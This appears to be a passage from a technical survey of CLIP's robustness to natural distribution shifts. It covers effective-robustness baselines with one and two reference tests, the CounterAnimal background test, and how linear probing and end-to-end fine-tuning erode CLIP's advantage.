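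Outlier features were measured with kurtosis, the average fourth power of the entries after rescaling them to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Normally distributed entries have a kurtosis of about 3, and a few very large entries push it far higher. Many zero-shot CLIP encoders had values well above 3. Values fell after fine-tuning on ImageNet, and were close to 3 for networks trained only on ImageNet or ImageNet-Captions. High kurtosis is therefore a sign of robustness in this group of models, but not a guarantee, and some robust encoders lacked outlier features. The comparison also does not show that outlier features cause robustness.

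As another possible sign of robustness, Crabbé and colleagues counted how many distinct human concepts, such as objects or textures, each encoder's features represented. Robust CLIP models represented many, but so did the CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions, which are not robust. Representing many concepts therefore seems to come from learning with captions, and it does not by itself make a model effectively robust.

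Robust models also make different mistakes, which violates the assumption behind Mania and Sra's explanation of the linear trend. Andreassen and colleagues compared pairs of models and measured how often the weaker one classified a picture correctly that the stronger one got wrong. This happened more often when one of the pair was zero-shot CLIP, or a JFT network stopped partway through fine-tuning, than when both were ordinary ImageNet models. About 4.8% of ImageNet's test pictures were misclassified by every ordinary model in their collection. Zero-shot CLIP classified about 8% of these correctly, and the JFT network classified 10% correctly, or 237 pictures. The researchers examined all 237 and found no pattern in them.

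## Whether the advantage survives a different choice of tests

Nearly all the effective robustness (ρ) figures given so far use ImageNet as the reference test. This suits a network trained on ImageNet, because the test matches its training data. CLIP was trained on web images, so ImageNet is partly unfamiliar to it too. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) argue in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that this mismatch can by itself make a web-trained model look robust. The model's ImageNet accuracy understates its accuracy on data like its own training data, so the baseline trend predicts a low accuracy on the shifted test, which the model then beats.

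### Swapping the reference test

To check this, Shi and colleagues needed a reference test that matches the training data of web-trained models. They labelled web pictures much as Fang and colleagues had, by matching the accompanying text to ImageNet's class names. For every class with at least 100 labelled pictures, they kept 50 out of training to use as test pictures. This gave 22,550 test pictures in 451 classes from YFCC, the Flickr collection, and 20,400 in 408 classes from LAION, the general web collection.

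They then compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. At equal accuracy on ImageNet, the YFCC models did better on ImageNetV2, except at extremely low accuracies. At equal accuracy on the YFCC test, the ImageNet models mostly did better. Only the reference test differed between the two comparisons, and each group looked more robust when that test came from the other group's training data.

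The same reversal occurs without CLIP. Miller and colleagues found that ImageNet classifiers are more accurate on CIFAR-10.2 than CIFAR-10 classifiers with the same CIFAR-10 accuracy. Shi and colleagues found that the ImageNet classifiers are less accurate there when the two groups are matched on ImageNet accuracy instead.

### A baseline with two reference tests

Their remedy is to predict shifted accuracy from both reference tests at once. If x is a model's accuracy on ImageNet and y its accuracy on the web test, the baseline trend becomes

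logit β(x, y) = w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b

and effective robustness is, as before, the shifted accuracy minus β(x, y). With one reference test, each model is a point on a flat chart and the baseline is a line. With two, each model is a point in three-dimensional space, and the baseline is a tilted plane. The weights w₁ and w₂ are the plane's slopes in the two reference directions.

Four invented models show how a plane can explain the reversal. Suppose that w₁ = w₂ = 0.5 and b = −0.3, and that all four lie exactly on the plane:

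| Model | ImageNet | Web test | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, trained on ImageNet | 70% | 50% | 53% |
| Weak, trained on ImageNet | 50% | 30% | 33% |
| Strong, trained on web data | 50% | 70% | 53% |
| Weak, trained on web data | 30% | 50% | 33% |

Of the two models with 50% accuracy on ImageNet, the web-trained one is 20 percentage points better on the shifted test. Of the two with 50% on the web test, the ImageNet-trained one is 20 points better on the shifted test. Yet all four have an effective robustness (ρ) of zero once the baseline includes both tests.

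Shi and colleagues fitted planes of this kind to real models by ordinary least squares. For the comparison with LAION, they used 37 models trained on ImageNet, 14 trained on up to 15 million LAION pictures and 56 trained on mixtures of the two. They trained on random subsets of each dataset, which gave models with a wide range of accuracies. With ImageNet as the only reference test, the baseline explained little of the variation in accuracy on drawings, with an R² of 0.216 on ImageNet-R and 0.281 on ImageNet-Sketch. With both reference tests, R² rose to 0.982 and 0.937. Adding a second predictor always improves a fit somewhat, but usually by less than this.

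The next table gives the average ρ, in percentage points, for three groups of web-trained models. The OpenCLIP models are downloaded models trained on 400 million LAION images.

| Shifted test | YFCC, one reference | YFCC, two | LAION, one reference | LAION, two | OpenCLIP, one reference | OpenCLIP, two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | +1.69 | −0.16 | +1.42 | −0.03 | +4.70 | +0.38 |
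| ImageNet-R | +3.44 | +1.07 | +9.48 | −0.65 | +39.80 | +7.49 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | +1.90 | +0.89 | +8.71 | −1.10 | +38.92 | −1.31 |
| ObjectNet | +3.32 | +1.27 | +4.24 | +1.77 | +6.94 | −1.35 |
| Average | +2.59 | +0.77 | +5.96 | 0.00 | +22.59 | +1.30 |

These values can't be compared directly with the earlier ones for CLIP, because Shi and colleagues fitted even their single-reference line to all the models, including the web-trained ones. The ImageNet models therefore fall below that line, with an average ρ of −5.05 pp in the LAION comparison. The gap between the ImageNet and web-trained models is about 11 pp with one reference test and practically zero with two.

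The plane was fitted partly to the LAION models, so their average of zero is weaker evidence than it looks. The OpenCLIP models are a harder test because they played no part in the fit, had far more training data than any model that did, and use a vision transformer instead of a ResNet. The plane still predicted their accuracy to within about 1.4 pp on three of the four tests. On ImageNet-R its prediction was 7.49 pp too low. The average error is only 1.30 pp partly because the errors on sketches and ObjectNet have the opposite sign. Models trained on YFCC with SLIP, which adds SimCLR to CLIP's training, also kept an average ρ of 3.19 pp. Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from that, because SimCLR trains on altered copies of the pictures and so may change what counts as the training distribution.

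### What to hold constant

The method needs a test set drawn from each model's training data. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so the ρ of the original CLIP under two reference tests is unknown. The results above are for open reproductions.

Results with the second reference test are also hard to interpret. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found many drawings in LAION, so a test drawn from LAION probably contains some too. A model that has learned to recognise drawings will then do better on both the web test and ImageNet-Sketch, and holding its web accuracy constant removes part of the ability that ImageNet-Sketch is meant to measure. Shi and colleagues assume that ImageNet and the web collections are closer to each other than to the shifted tests, and they acknowledge that the shifted tests may be less of a shift for models trained on large web datasets. The problem is much smaller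 for ImageNetV2, which consists of photographs. There the apparent advantage does seem to come mostly from the choice of reference test.

The choice of baseline doesn't affect which model will classify the most sketches correctly, but it matters to a researcher asking whether CLIP's way of training makes a model more robust than ordinary training does. For that question, it is reasonable to account for what each model has learned about the data it trained on, and most of the advantage then disappears.

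Shi and colleagues' conclusion makes their disagreement with Fang and colleagues look larger than it is. Neither group finds much benefit from the training method itself. Fang and colleagues found that the content of the training data accounts for nearly all of CLIP's effective robustness. They count that as a gain in robustness, while Shi and colleagues count it as ordinary accuracy on a second familiar distribution.

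Shi and colleagues intend their two-reference measure for comparing models with different training data, and recommend using it alongside the single-reference measure. The two can rank models quite differently when all the models have the same training data. Among the LAION models on ImageNetV2, the rank correlation between the single-reference ρ (with the LAION test as reference) and the two-reference ρ was −0.49.

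### CounterAnimal, a test built from CLIP's mistakes

The shifted tests can favour one group of models too. ImageNet-A, for example, consists of pictures that an ImageNet-trained network got wrong. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, did the reverse and built a test, CounterAnimal, from the weak spots of a CLIP model:

1. Download the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each of many ImageNet animals from iNaturalist, a site where people post wildlife observations.
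2. Remove mislabelled, damaged and unclear pictures by hand.
3. Label the background of each picture, such as snow, grass, water or sky.
4. Classify the pictures with a CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, and keep the animals for which accuracy differs by more than 5 pp between backgrounds.
5. For each of these animals, put the background with the highest accuracy in an "easy" group and the one with the lowest in a "hard" group.

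The resulting dataset covers 45 animals, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. The CLIP model used to select the photographs correctly classified 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass. It correctly classified 87.8% of vultures against the sky and 41.8% of those in trees.

Later papers often call the groups "common" and "uncommon", although the backgrounds were grouped by accuracy, not frequency. Wang, Lin and colleagues counted backgrounds in the 100 LAION-5B pictures that best matched each animal's name, and found that the easy background was more frequent for 36 of 44 animals. For arctic foxes and ptarmigans, though, grass (the hard background) was slightly more frequent than snow.

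Every CLIP model tested lost accuracy on the hard group. The model used to select the pictures lost 30.2 pp, and OpenAI's models lost between 13 and 24 pp. Using more training data barely reduced the loss, but using better data reduced it more. Among ViT-B/16 models, the loss was 20.9 pp after training on 400 million LAION pictures, 20.0 pp after training on 2 billion, and 14.4 pp after training on 2 billion that had passed a stricter filter.

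Networks trained on ImageNet mostly lost less, between 7.7 and 20.3 percentage points, partly because they started from higher accuracy. For a fair comparison, the table pairs models with similar scores on the easy group. It also includes CounterAnimal-I, a test that Wang, Lin and colleagues built by the same procedure but with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 in place of CLIP.

| Test | Model | Easy group | Hard group | Drop |
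|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterAnimal | OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 pp |
| CounterAnimal | ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 pp |
| CounterAnimal-I | OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 | 81.7% | 67.6% | 14.1 pp |
| CounterAnimal-I | ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet | 82.4% | 59.5% | 22.9 pp |

CLIP is about 5 pp worse than its counterpart on the test built from CLIP's mistakes, and 8 pp better on the test built from an ImageNet network's mistakes. CLIP's own drop hardly differs between the two tests, but the drop of the ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 rises from 10.0 pp on the first to 18.4 pp on the second. The same kind of reversal occurs with the reference tests.

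CounterAnimal is therefore good evidence that CLIP is not robust to every natural shift, but not that CLIP is less robust than ImageNet networks in general. CLIP's disadvantage also shrinks with better models. The strongest CLIP-type model in the comparison, a ViT-H/14 with larger input images and filtered training data, dropped from 90.2% to 83.7% accuracy, less than any of the ImageNet networks did.

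Wang, Lin and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why CLIP's training should not protect it from misleading backgrounds. They analyse a simplified CLIP with linear encoders, where each picture has one feature for the object and one for the background. Matching pictures to captions trains the model to use any feature that goes with the caption. If the background feature is strong enough and nearly always agrees with the object, the trained model misclassifies about half or more of the pictures where the two disagree. In a small experiment with coloured digits, contrastive and ordinary training were equally vulnerable to misleading colours. When shape and colour each agreed with the label 90% of the time, both methods got 50.1% accuracy on digits with the colours mostly reversed.

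### Whether backgrounds cause the drop

A lower score on the hard group does not prove that the background caused it, because the two groups may differ in other ways. For example, a flamingo photographed against the sky is usually flying, while one in water is usually standing.

Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, tested this by removing the background. They used a segmentation model to cut out the animal, enlarged it to fill the picture on plain grey, and gave the result to CLIP. The gap between the groups shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 pp for CLIP ViT-L/14, but it should have vanished if backgrounds were the only cause. With AlphaCLIP, a variant that receives the animal's outline as an extra input along with the background, the gap shrank only from 17.0 to 15.2 pp. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the hard photographs are inherently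 harder by about 8 to 10 pp. Removing the background may not account for all of the 6.5 pp reduction for CLIP ViT-L/14, since the animal was also enlarged.

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, looked instead at which part of the picture each wrong answer depended on. Their method groups patches of the picture that CLIP represents similarly, blocks one group at a time inside the network, and measures how much the match between picture and class name weakens. They counted an error as background-driven if the parts that matter most lie mainly outside the animal. For the remaining errors, they asked GPT-4o whether the true and predicted classes look alike.

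CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Only 6.2% of the errors on easy photographs and 7.3% of those on hard ones were background-driven, or about 2.0% and 3.4% of the photographs in each group. Background-driven errors therefore account for 1.4 percentage points of the 14.5-point gap. About 60% of the errors were confusions between similar-looking animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

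This estimate gives backgrounds a much smaller role than Rubinstein and colleagues found, and it is probably too low. CLIP could rely mainly on the bird in a picture and still use the grass around it to choose between two similar species. Agarwal and colleagues' method would count the resulting error as a confusion between similar animals, even though cutting out the bird would correct it. Backgrounds probably cause between a tenth and a little under half of the drop. Neither study tested ImageNet-trained networks, so neither explains why CLIP loses more on CounterAnimal than those networks do. Some difference of this kind was to be expected, because Wang, Lin and colleagues chose pictures that are hard for CLIP, whatever makes them hard.

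To separate the causes, Agarwal and colleagues made a larger test called COVAR. They took 50 pictures from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in front of 20 backgrounds, such as a beach or a living room. They then made 11 more versions of each of the resulting 33,000 pictures by changing the object's size or viewpoint, or by flipping, rotating, shifting or cropping the picture. Raters gave the edited pictures 4.86 out of 5 for preserving the object, according to the supplement to the paper's 2026 conference version, *Concept Regions Matter*.

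New backgrounds alone lowered the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 by 23.8 pp on average. Some classes were almost unaffected, and others lost more than 50 pp. Size and viewpoint mattered even more. These are the results for two of the 18 models in the comparison:

| Version of the pictures | OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 trained on 5 billion filtered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| New backgrounds only | 56.5% | 65.2% |
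| Also flipped left to right | 56.7% | 65.4% |
| Also rotated | 49.2% | 61.7% |
| Also flipped upside down | 46.9% | 55.0% |
| Also made smaller | 28.3% | 39.3% |
| Also seen from another viewpoint | 26.7% | 36.7% |

Making the object smaller also raised the share of background-driven errors in OpenAI's model from 17% to 30%, presumably because more of the picture was background. Changing the viewpoint did not affect that share. The models' weakness with new viewpoints agrees with Tu and colleagues' result for unusual poses. COVAR's pictures are synthetic, and the new viewpoints come from a model that estimates an object's three-dimensional shape from one picture, so some of the lost accuracy may come from errors in the generated pictures. All 18 models are CLIP-type, so COVAR, like the two replies to CounterAnimal, cannot show whether ImageNet networks would do better or worse.

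*From What to How* (2025) searched for features that make CLIP too confident in an ImageNet class and found more than 220 cases of failure. CLIP was still better than linear classifiers at telling true members of a class from pictures that only contained a misleading feature. It did much worse when a class name had two meanings, such as "crane" (a bird or a machine), or when the picture contained text.

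Recent papers such as *SwordBench* (2026) still use CounterAnimal to test whether models rely on backgrounds. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) uses CounterAnimal's photographs in a stricter design. A classifier learns to distinguish two similar birds, such as ptarmigans and prairie chickens, from pictures that show each bird on only one background. The test then includes pictures with the backgrounds swapped. A classifier that relied on the background would call a ptarmigan on grass a prairie chicken, and that error is easier to interpret than a lower average accuracy over 45 animals.

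## How fine-tuning wears the advantage away

The advantage measured so far is for zero-shot CLIP, which is given only the class names. People who have labelled images for their task will usually fine-tune on them. Fine-tuning on ImageNet raises CLIP's accuracy there by 9 or 10 percentage points, but removes much of its advantage on shifted tests and practically all of it on ImageNetV2.

### What a linear probe does to CLIP

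CLIP's developers fitted a linear probe to ImageNet's training images in 2021. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 pp to 85.4%, a gain that had previously taken the field roughly three years. Of the seven shifted tests, only ImageNetV2 improved clearly, by 5.8 pp. Accuracy fell by 4.7 pp on ImageNet-R, 3.8 pp on ObjectNet, 2.8 pp on sketches and 1.9 pp on ImageNet-A, and hardly changed on the two sets of video frames. The average over all seven fell by about 1 pp.

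The developers did not know whether end-to-end fine-tuning would have the same effect. Wortsman and colleagues ran both kinds of training on the same model, ViT-L/14@336px:

| Test set | Zero-shot | Linear probe | End-to-end fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (reference) | 76.6% | 85.2% | 86.2% |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.5% | 75.8% | 76.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0% | 85.3% | 79.8% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9% | 58.7% | 57.9% |
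| ObjectNet | 69.1% | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7% | 76.1% | 65.4% |
| Average of the five shifted tests | 73.4% | 72.6% | 68.6% |

End-to-end fine-tuning scores 1 pp higher than the probe on ImageNet but 4 pp lower on average across the shifted tests. Its relative robustness (τ), the change in shifted accuracy compared with the zero-shot model, is negative on every shifted test except ImageNetV2 and falls to −12.3 pp on ImageNet-A.

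CLIP's developers also fitted the probe to 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 pictures per class. Probes fitted to a few pictures were still more robust than ordinary ImageNet models. This advantage shrank gradually as more pictures raised the probes' ImageNet accuracy, and it was mostly gone with the full training set. Zero-shot CLIP was also clearly more robust than a few-shot probe with the same ImageNet accuracy.

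The smooth curve for CLIP on ImageNet may not hold for other tasks with few examples. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues, 2023) compared many pretrained models and training methods on small amounts of data and found that no model was usually the most robust. Some methods that improve robustness when data are plentiful failed to do so on some datasets when data were scarce.

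### How both accuracies can rise while effective robustness falls

On ImageNetV2, fine-tuning improves CLIP and still destroys its effective robustness (ρ). The reason is that ρ compares the model with an ordinary one of the same reference accuracy, and fine-tuning changes which ordinary model that is. Andreassen and colleagues fitted this baseline for ImageNetV2:

logit(β(x)) = 0.9225 × logit(x) − 0.4896

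Applied to the scores above, it gives:

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Predicted by the baseline | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 70.5% | 64.7% | +5.8 pp |
| Linear probe | 85.2% | 75.8% | 75.5% | +0.3 pp |
| End-to-end fine-tuning | 86.2% | 76.8% | 76.9% | −0.1 pp |

End-to-end fine-tuning raises CLIP's accuracy from 76.6% to 86.2% on ImageNet, but by only 6.3 pp on ImageNetV2. An ordinary model with the same ImageNet improvement would gain about 12.2 pp on ImageNetV2. This shortfall eliminates the effective robustness CLIP had on ImageNetV2 before fine-tuning.

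#### The path during training

To see when networks lose their advantage, Andreassen and colleagues tested them after every pass through the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned six standard networks pretrained on ImageNet, ranging from AlexNet to a wide ResNet, on CIFAR-10. They also fine-tuned Google's Big Transfer (BiT) models on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. The BiT models are ResNets pretrained on ImageNet, the larger ImageNet-21k, or JFT.

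Pretrained networks started with ρ near zero because their new final layer was random. During fine-tuning, ρ rose, peaked and then declined, while accuracy kept rising on both the reference and shifted tests. On CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, ρ had vanished by the time training converged. Networks trained from random weights had no significant ρ at any stage. The pattern was much the same with different learning rates and two loss functions.

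The results were also similar whether the researchers trained the whole network or only its final layer. They checked this on the six standard networks, and most of the BiT results come from training the final layer alone. A network can therefore lose its effective robustness even when its features don't change.

The early rise in ρ is partly arithmetic. If a model does no better on the shifted test than on the reference test, its ρ cannot exceed its reference accuracy minus the shifted accuracy that the baseline predicts. On the fit for CIFAR-10.1, this limit is about 1 pp for a model with 10% reference accuracy, 14 pp at 70% and 4 pp at 98%, so even a perfectly robust model's ρ would rise and then fall as it learned. When Andreassen and colleagues divided ρ by this limit, the early rise disappeared and the ratio mostly declined throughout fine-tuning. The pretrained network therefore seems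 to be closest to perfect robustness early in fine-tuning and to move steadily away from it.

#### What is left at the end

Fine-tuning removes ρ more completely on ImageNetV2 than on the other test sets. A large BiT model that had lost its ρ on ImageNetV2 still had some on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet at the end of the same training run. Its accuracy on both stopped at around 60%, and the researchers do not know why these sets behave differently. Crabbé and colleagues found that the robustness of OpenCLIP's CLIP models over five ImageNet shifts fell after fine-tuning on ImageNet but remained significant.

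Fine-tuned CLIP also keeps some of its unusual behaviour. Andreassen and colleagues found that after linear probing, its mistakes still overlapped less with other models' mistakes than is typical between ordinary models, even though its effective robustness (ρ) on ImageNetV2 was about zero. Pretraining therefore still affects which images the model gets right, even when its overall accuracy is no longer unusual.

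#### What raises the peak

Andreassen and colleagues found that effective robustness peaked higher in larger models and in those pretrained on more varied data. The gain from adding JFT images stopped at about 32 million, which they suspect is because every model in that comparison was pretrained for the same number of steps. Models pretrained on ImageNet-21k peaked about 1 pp lower on CIFAR-10.1 if they were trained on the narrower ImageNet-1k before CIFAR-10. The researchers could not explain why, contrary to the trend, one small BiT model had its highest peak after pretraining on the smallest dataset.

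Fine-tuning on only the 5,000 hardest pictures in CIFAR-10 also gave a higher ρ than fine-tuning on 5,000 random ones, and the 5,000 easiest gave a lower ρ. This is possibly because CIFAR-10.1 contains more hard pictures than CIFAR-10, so the hard training pictures resemble it more. But the networks trained on hard pictures were less accurate overall. Starting with all the pictures and gradually dropping the easy ones did not raise the final ρ.

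#### Forgetting is not the cause

Fine-tuning makes a network forget other things it could do, which is one possible explanation for the loss of ρ. In *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP*, Xia (2026) measured this forgetting in a small CLIP model. Before fine-tuning, the model correctly classified 60.2% of CIFAR-100, a 100-class dataset it had not been trained on. Its accuracy there averaged 11.3% after end-to-end fine-tuning on satellite images and 8.5% after fine-tuning on cat and dog breeds.

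Andreassen and colleagues tested the connection with a publicly available ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. Fine-tuning it to 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10 cut its ImageNet accuracy from 69% to 39%. When they kept mixing ImageNet images into the training, it retained 63%, but its ρ on CIFAR-10.1 still vanished. Keeping ImageNet's class labels during fine-tuning and penalizing movement of the final layer away from its pretrained weights did not help either. A model can therefore keep most of its accuracy on the pretraining task and still lose its effective robustness on new images from the current task.

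### Feature distortion

End-to-end fine-tuning lowered CLIP's shifted accuracy much more than the linear probe did, although both left ρ near zero on ImageNetV2. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, offer an explanation for this extra loss. They analyse a network with two linear layers:

f(x) = vᵀBx

The input x has d numbers, the matrix B turns them into k features, and the head v combines the features into a prediction. The true answer has the same form, with the ideal values B\* and v\*. Pretraining has supplied a matrix B₀ close to B\*, but the head starts at random. Fine-tuning then minimises the squared error over the task's examples, which form the rows of a matrix X with answers Y:

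L = ‖XBᵀv − Y‖²

The gradient with respect to the features is

∂L/∂B = 2v(XBᵀv − Y)ᵀX

Suppose the task's examples do not vary along a direction u, so that Xu = 0. Then the gradient times u is also zero, and training never changes how the features respond to u. Training does change how they respond to directions that occur in the task data, and the head, which all directions share, adapts to those changes. Shifted data also vary along u, so the adapted head is applied to features whose response to u has not changed.

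#### A worked example

A case with two inputs and one feature can be solved by hand. Suppose the true answer is x₁ + x₂ and pretraining has found exactly this feature, with a weight of 1 on each input. The correct head is then v = 1. In the task's data, x₂ is always 0.

A linear probe changes only v and finds v = 1, which is correct for every input. Full fine-tuning changes v and also the feature's weight on x₁, which we can call b. Training stops when v × b = 1, because the task data then fit perfectly. With very small steps, gradient descent also keeps v² − b² constant, and these two conditions fix the result:

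| Training | Starting head | Final head v | Final weight b on x₁ | Prediction for x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 (truth: 1) | Prediction for x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 (truth: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0 or 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Full fine-tuning | 3 | 2.85 | 0.35 | 1 | 2.85 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All four models are perfect on the task's own data, but the two that started with a poor head get x₂ wrong. Stopping early would not fix this, because a head that moves from 0 to 0.79, or from 3 to 2.85, never passes through 1.

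#### The general result

Kumar and colleagues prove a lower bound on the shifted error that holds at every moment of fine-tuning:

√(shifted error) ≥ √σ_min(Σ) × [ (cos θ / √k) × min(φ, φ²/‖w\*‖) / (1 + ‖w\*‖)² − ε ]

Here Σ describes how the shifted data vary, and σ_min(Σ) is the size of that variation in the direction where it is smallest. The angle θ is the largest one between the directions that the pretrained features use and the directions missing from the task data. The vector w\* holds the true weights, v\* combined with B\*, and ε is the error in the pretrained features. The quantity φ measures how far the starting head is from the ideal one:

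φ² = |(v₀ᵀv\*)² − (v\*ᵀv\*)²|

If the pretrained features are perfect, ε is zero. Fine-tuning from a random head then has some error on the shifted data throughout training, while a linear probe ends with none. If the features are poor, the −ε term can make the bound negative, so the bound no longer rules out that fine-tuning does better. On the reference data, full fine-tuning does better when the features have some error, because it can correct them and a probe cannot.

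#### Linear probing, then fine-tuning

Since the trouble starts with φ, the remedy is to begin with a better head:

1. Train only the head on the fixed pretrained features.
2. Starting from that head, fine-tune all the weights.

In the worked example this is the row with a starting head of 1, where nothing needs to move. Kumar and colleagues proved that the remedy works only for perfect features, so the case for it in practice rests on experiments. They ran these on six reference datasets with ten shifted tests between them, using CLIP's ViT-B/16 for ImageNet and ResNet-50 networks with various kinds of pretraining for the rest:

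| Method | Average reference accuracy | Average shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probe | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Compared with full fine-tuning alone, the two-step method gained 0.6 pp on the reference tests and 9.6 pp on the shifted ones. It takes about the same amount of compute, because the probe needs little to train. These are raw accuracies, so the gain is in τ, and the study does not report how much of it is effective robustness.

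The team also checked whether distortion was the cause. Even when they used the shifted test itself to choose when to stop training, full fine-tuning averaged only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for the probe. This agrees with a bound that holds throughout training. They then measured how far each picture's features moved during fine-tuning on a dataset of animal types. The average distance was 0.0188 for reference pictures and 0.0167 for shifted ones. As predicted, the features of shifted pictures moved less, but the difference is small, whereas in the linear model the features for unseen directions do not move at all. The two-step method moved the features only about a twentieth as far, which more strongly supports the idea that the starting head matters.

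### Why a good starting head does not save CLIP

CLIP does not need a random head, because its zero-shot classifier can serve as the head. Wortsman and colleagues started from that classifier, and end-to-end fine-tuning still lowered accuracy on the shifted average by 4.8 pp. The zero-shot head is good, but it misclassifies about a quarter of ImageNet images, so training can still reduce the loss considerably by changing the features. Fine-tuning may therefore still distort the features, though less than it would with a random head.

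Distortion cannot be the whole explanation, though. A linear probe leaves the features unchanged, yet it lowered ρ on ImageNetV2 from 5.8 pp to 0.3 pp. That loss must come from what the classifier learns about ImageNet. Distortion may account for much of the additional loss from end-to-end fine-tuning, such as the further 10.7 pp on ImageNet-A.

### Settings that the reference test does not reveal

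How much robustness a model loses also depends on training details that barely affect its reference accuracy. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-B/16 for ten passes through the data at two learning rates, 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁶, which set the size of each change to the weights. The two models' accuracy differed by 0.3 pp on ImageNet and by up to 8 pp under shift. Raising the learning rate from 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ increased ImageNet accuracy by 5 pp but lowered accuracy on the shifted tests by 8 pp.

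Developers normally pick the fine-tuning settings that score best on held-out reference data. This tends to select a high learning rate and so a less robust model. When two settings are nearly tied on reference data, their scores don't reveal how they differ on other data. Averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning largely removes the problem.

Published results for plain end-to-end fine-tuning of the same model show how large the effect can be. All the scores below are for ViT-B/16:

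| Source | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, before fine-tuning | 68.3% | 61.9% | 77.7% | 48.3% | 50.0% |
| Kumar and colleagues, 2022 | 81.7% | 71.5% | 52.4% | 40.5% | 27.8% |
| *StarFT*, 2025 | 81.3% | 71.7% | 71.3% | 49.1% | 44.5% |
| *The Geometry of Robustness*, 2026 | 81.3% | 70.6% | 65.6% | 45.1% | 36.6% |

The 2025 scores come from *StarFT* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues), and the most recent ones from *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026). The three fine-tuned models score within 0.4 pp of each other on ImageNet and about 1 pp on ImageNetV2, but they differ by up to 19 pp on ImageNet-R and 17 pp on ImageNet-A. Kumar and colleagues' model, which started with a randomly initialized head, scores lowest on drawings and on ImageNet-A, as their theory would suggest. The recipes differ in other ways too, so the head may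 not be the only reason.

Random variation between training runs does not explain the difference. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) reports fine-tuned scores for this model that nearly match those in *The Geometry of Robustness*, and scores from three runs with different random seeds varied by 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points on each test. A loss quoted for "fine-tuned CLIP" therefore applies only to the recipe used, and a baseline with a harsh recipe will make a new method look better than it is.

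The length of training also matters. *Re-calibrated Contrastive Loss for Transformation-Aware Prompt Conditioning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended the training of several recent fine-tuning methods. The methods' reference accuracy fell, as did the harmonic mean of their reference and shifted accuracy, which is low if either accuracy is low. This is worse than what Andreassen and colleagues saw, where ρ fell while both accuracies were still rising.

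### Shortcuts learned from the task data

Another explanation for the loss is that fine-tuning teaches the model cues that work only on the reference data. CLIP's developers wondered whether the 9.2 pp gain on ImageNet came mainly from such spurious correlations, but said they had no confident answer. If it did, that would explain why even a linear probe loses effective robustness, since a new classifier can put weight on misleading features while the features themselves stay fixed.

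To motivate a training method that discourages reliance on cues such as the background, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet with its original image-caption matching loss. They then tested it on Waterbirds, a set of images of land birds and water birds against land or water backgrounds. Accuracy changed little where bird and background matched (+0.2 pp for land birds on land, +0.9 pp for water birds on water), but fell by 4.9 pp for land birds on water and by 4.4 pp for water birds on land. The model had apparently come to rely more on the background, although it had never trained on these images.

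Their own results for ordinary fine-tuning, without the caption loss, fit this account less well. Accuracy on the worst of the four groups rose slightly, from 25.9% for zero-shot CLIP to 27.1%, while average accuracy over all images fell from 87.1% to 85.6%. Zero-shot CLIP already did very badly on that group, so much of the dependence on backgrounds came from pretraining.

The team also tested the caption-trained model on PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven classes. After fine-tuning, accuracy hardly changed on photographs, except for people, where it rose by 11 pp. It mostly fell on the other styles, for example by 12 pp for cartoon dogs and 9 pp for sketched elephants, but it again rose for people, by 31 pp in sketches. Backgrounds cannot explain much of this, since sketches usually have little background. A simpler description is that the model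 lost some ability with drawings after training on photographs. Shortcuts probably contribute to the loss, but these experiments do not show that they cause most of it.

### When full fine-tuning does better

Full fine-tuning still beats a linear probe under shift when the shifted images are close to the reference images, because its better fit to the reference data then carries over. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning reached 92.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 against the probe's 82.7%, and 71.5% on ImageNetV2 against 69.7%. These are the two test sets made by repeating the original collection procedure.

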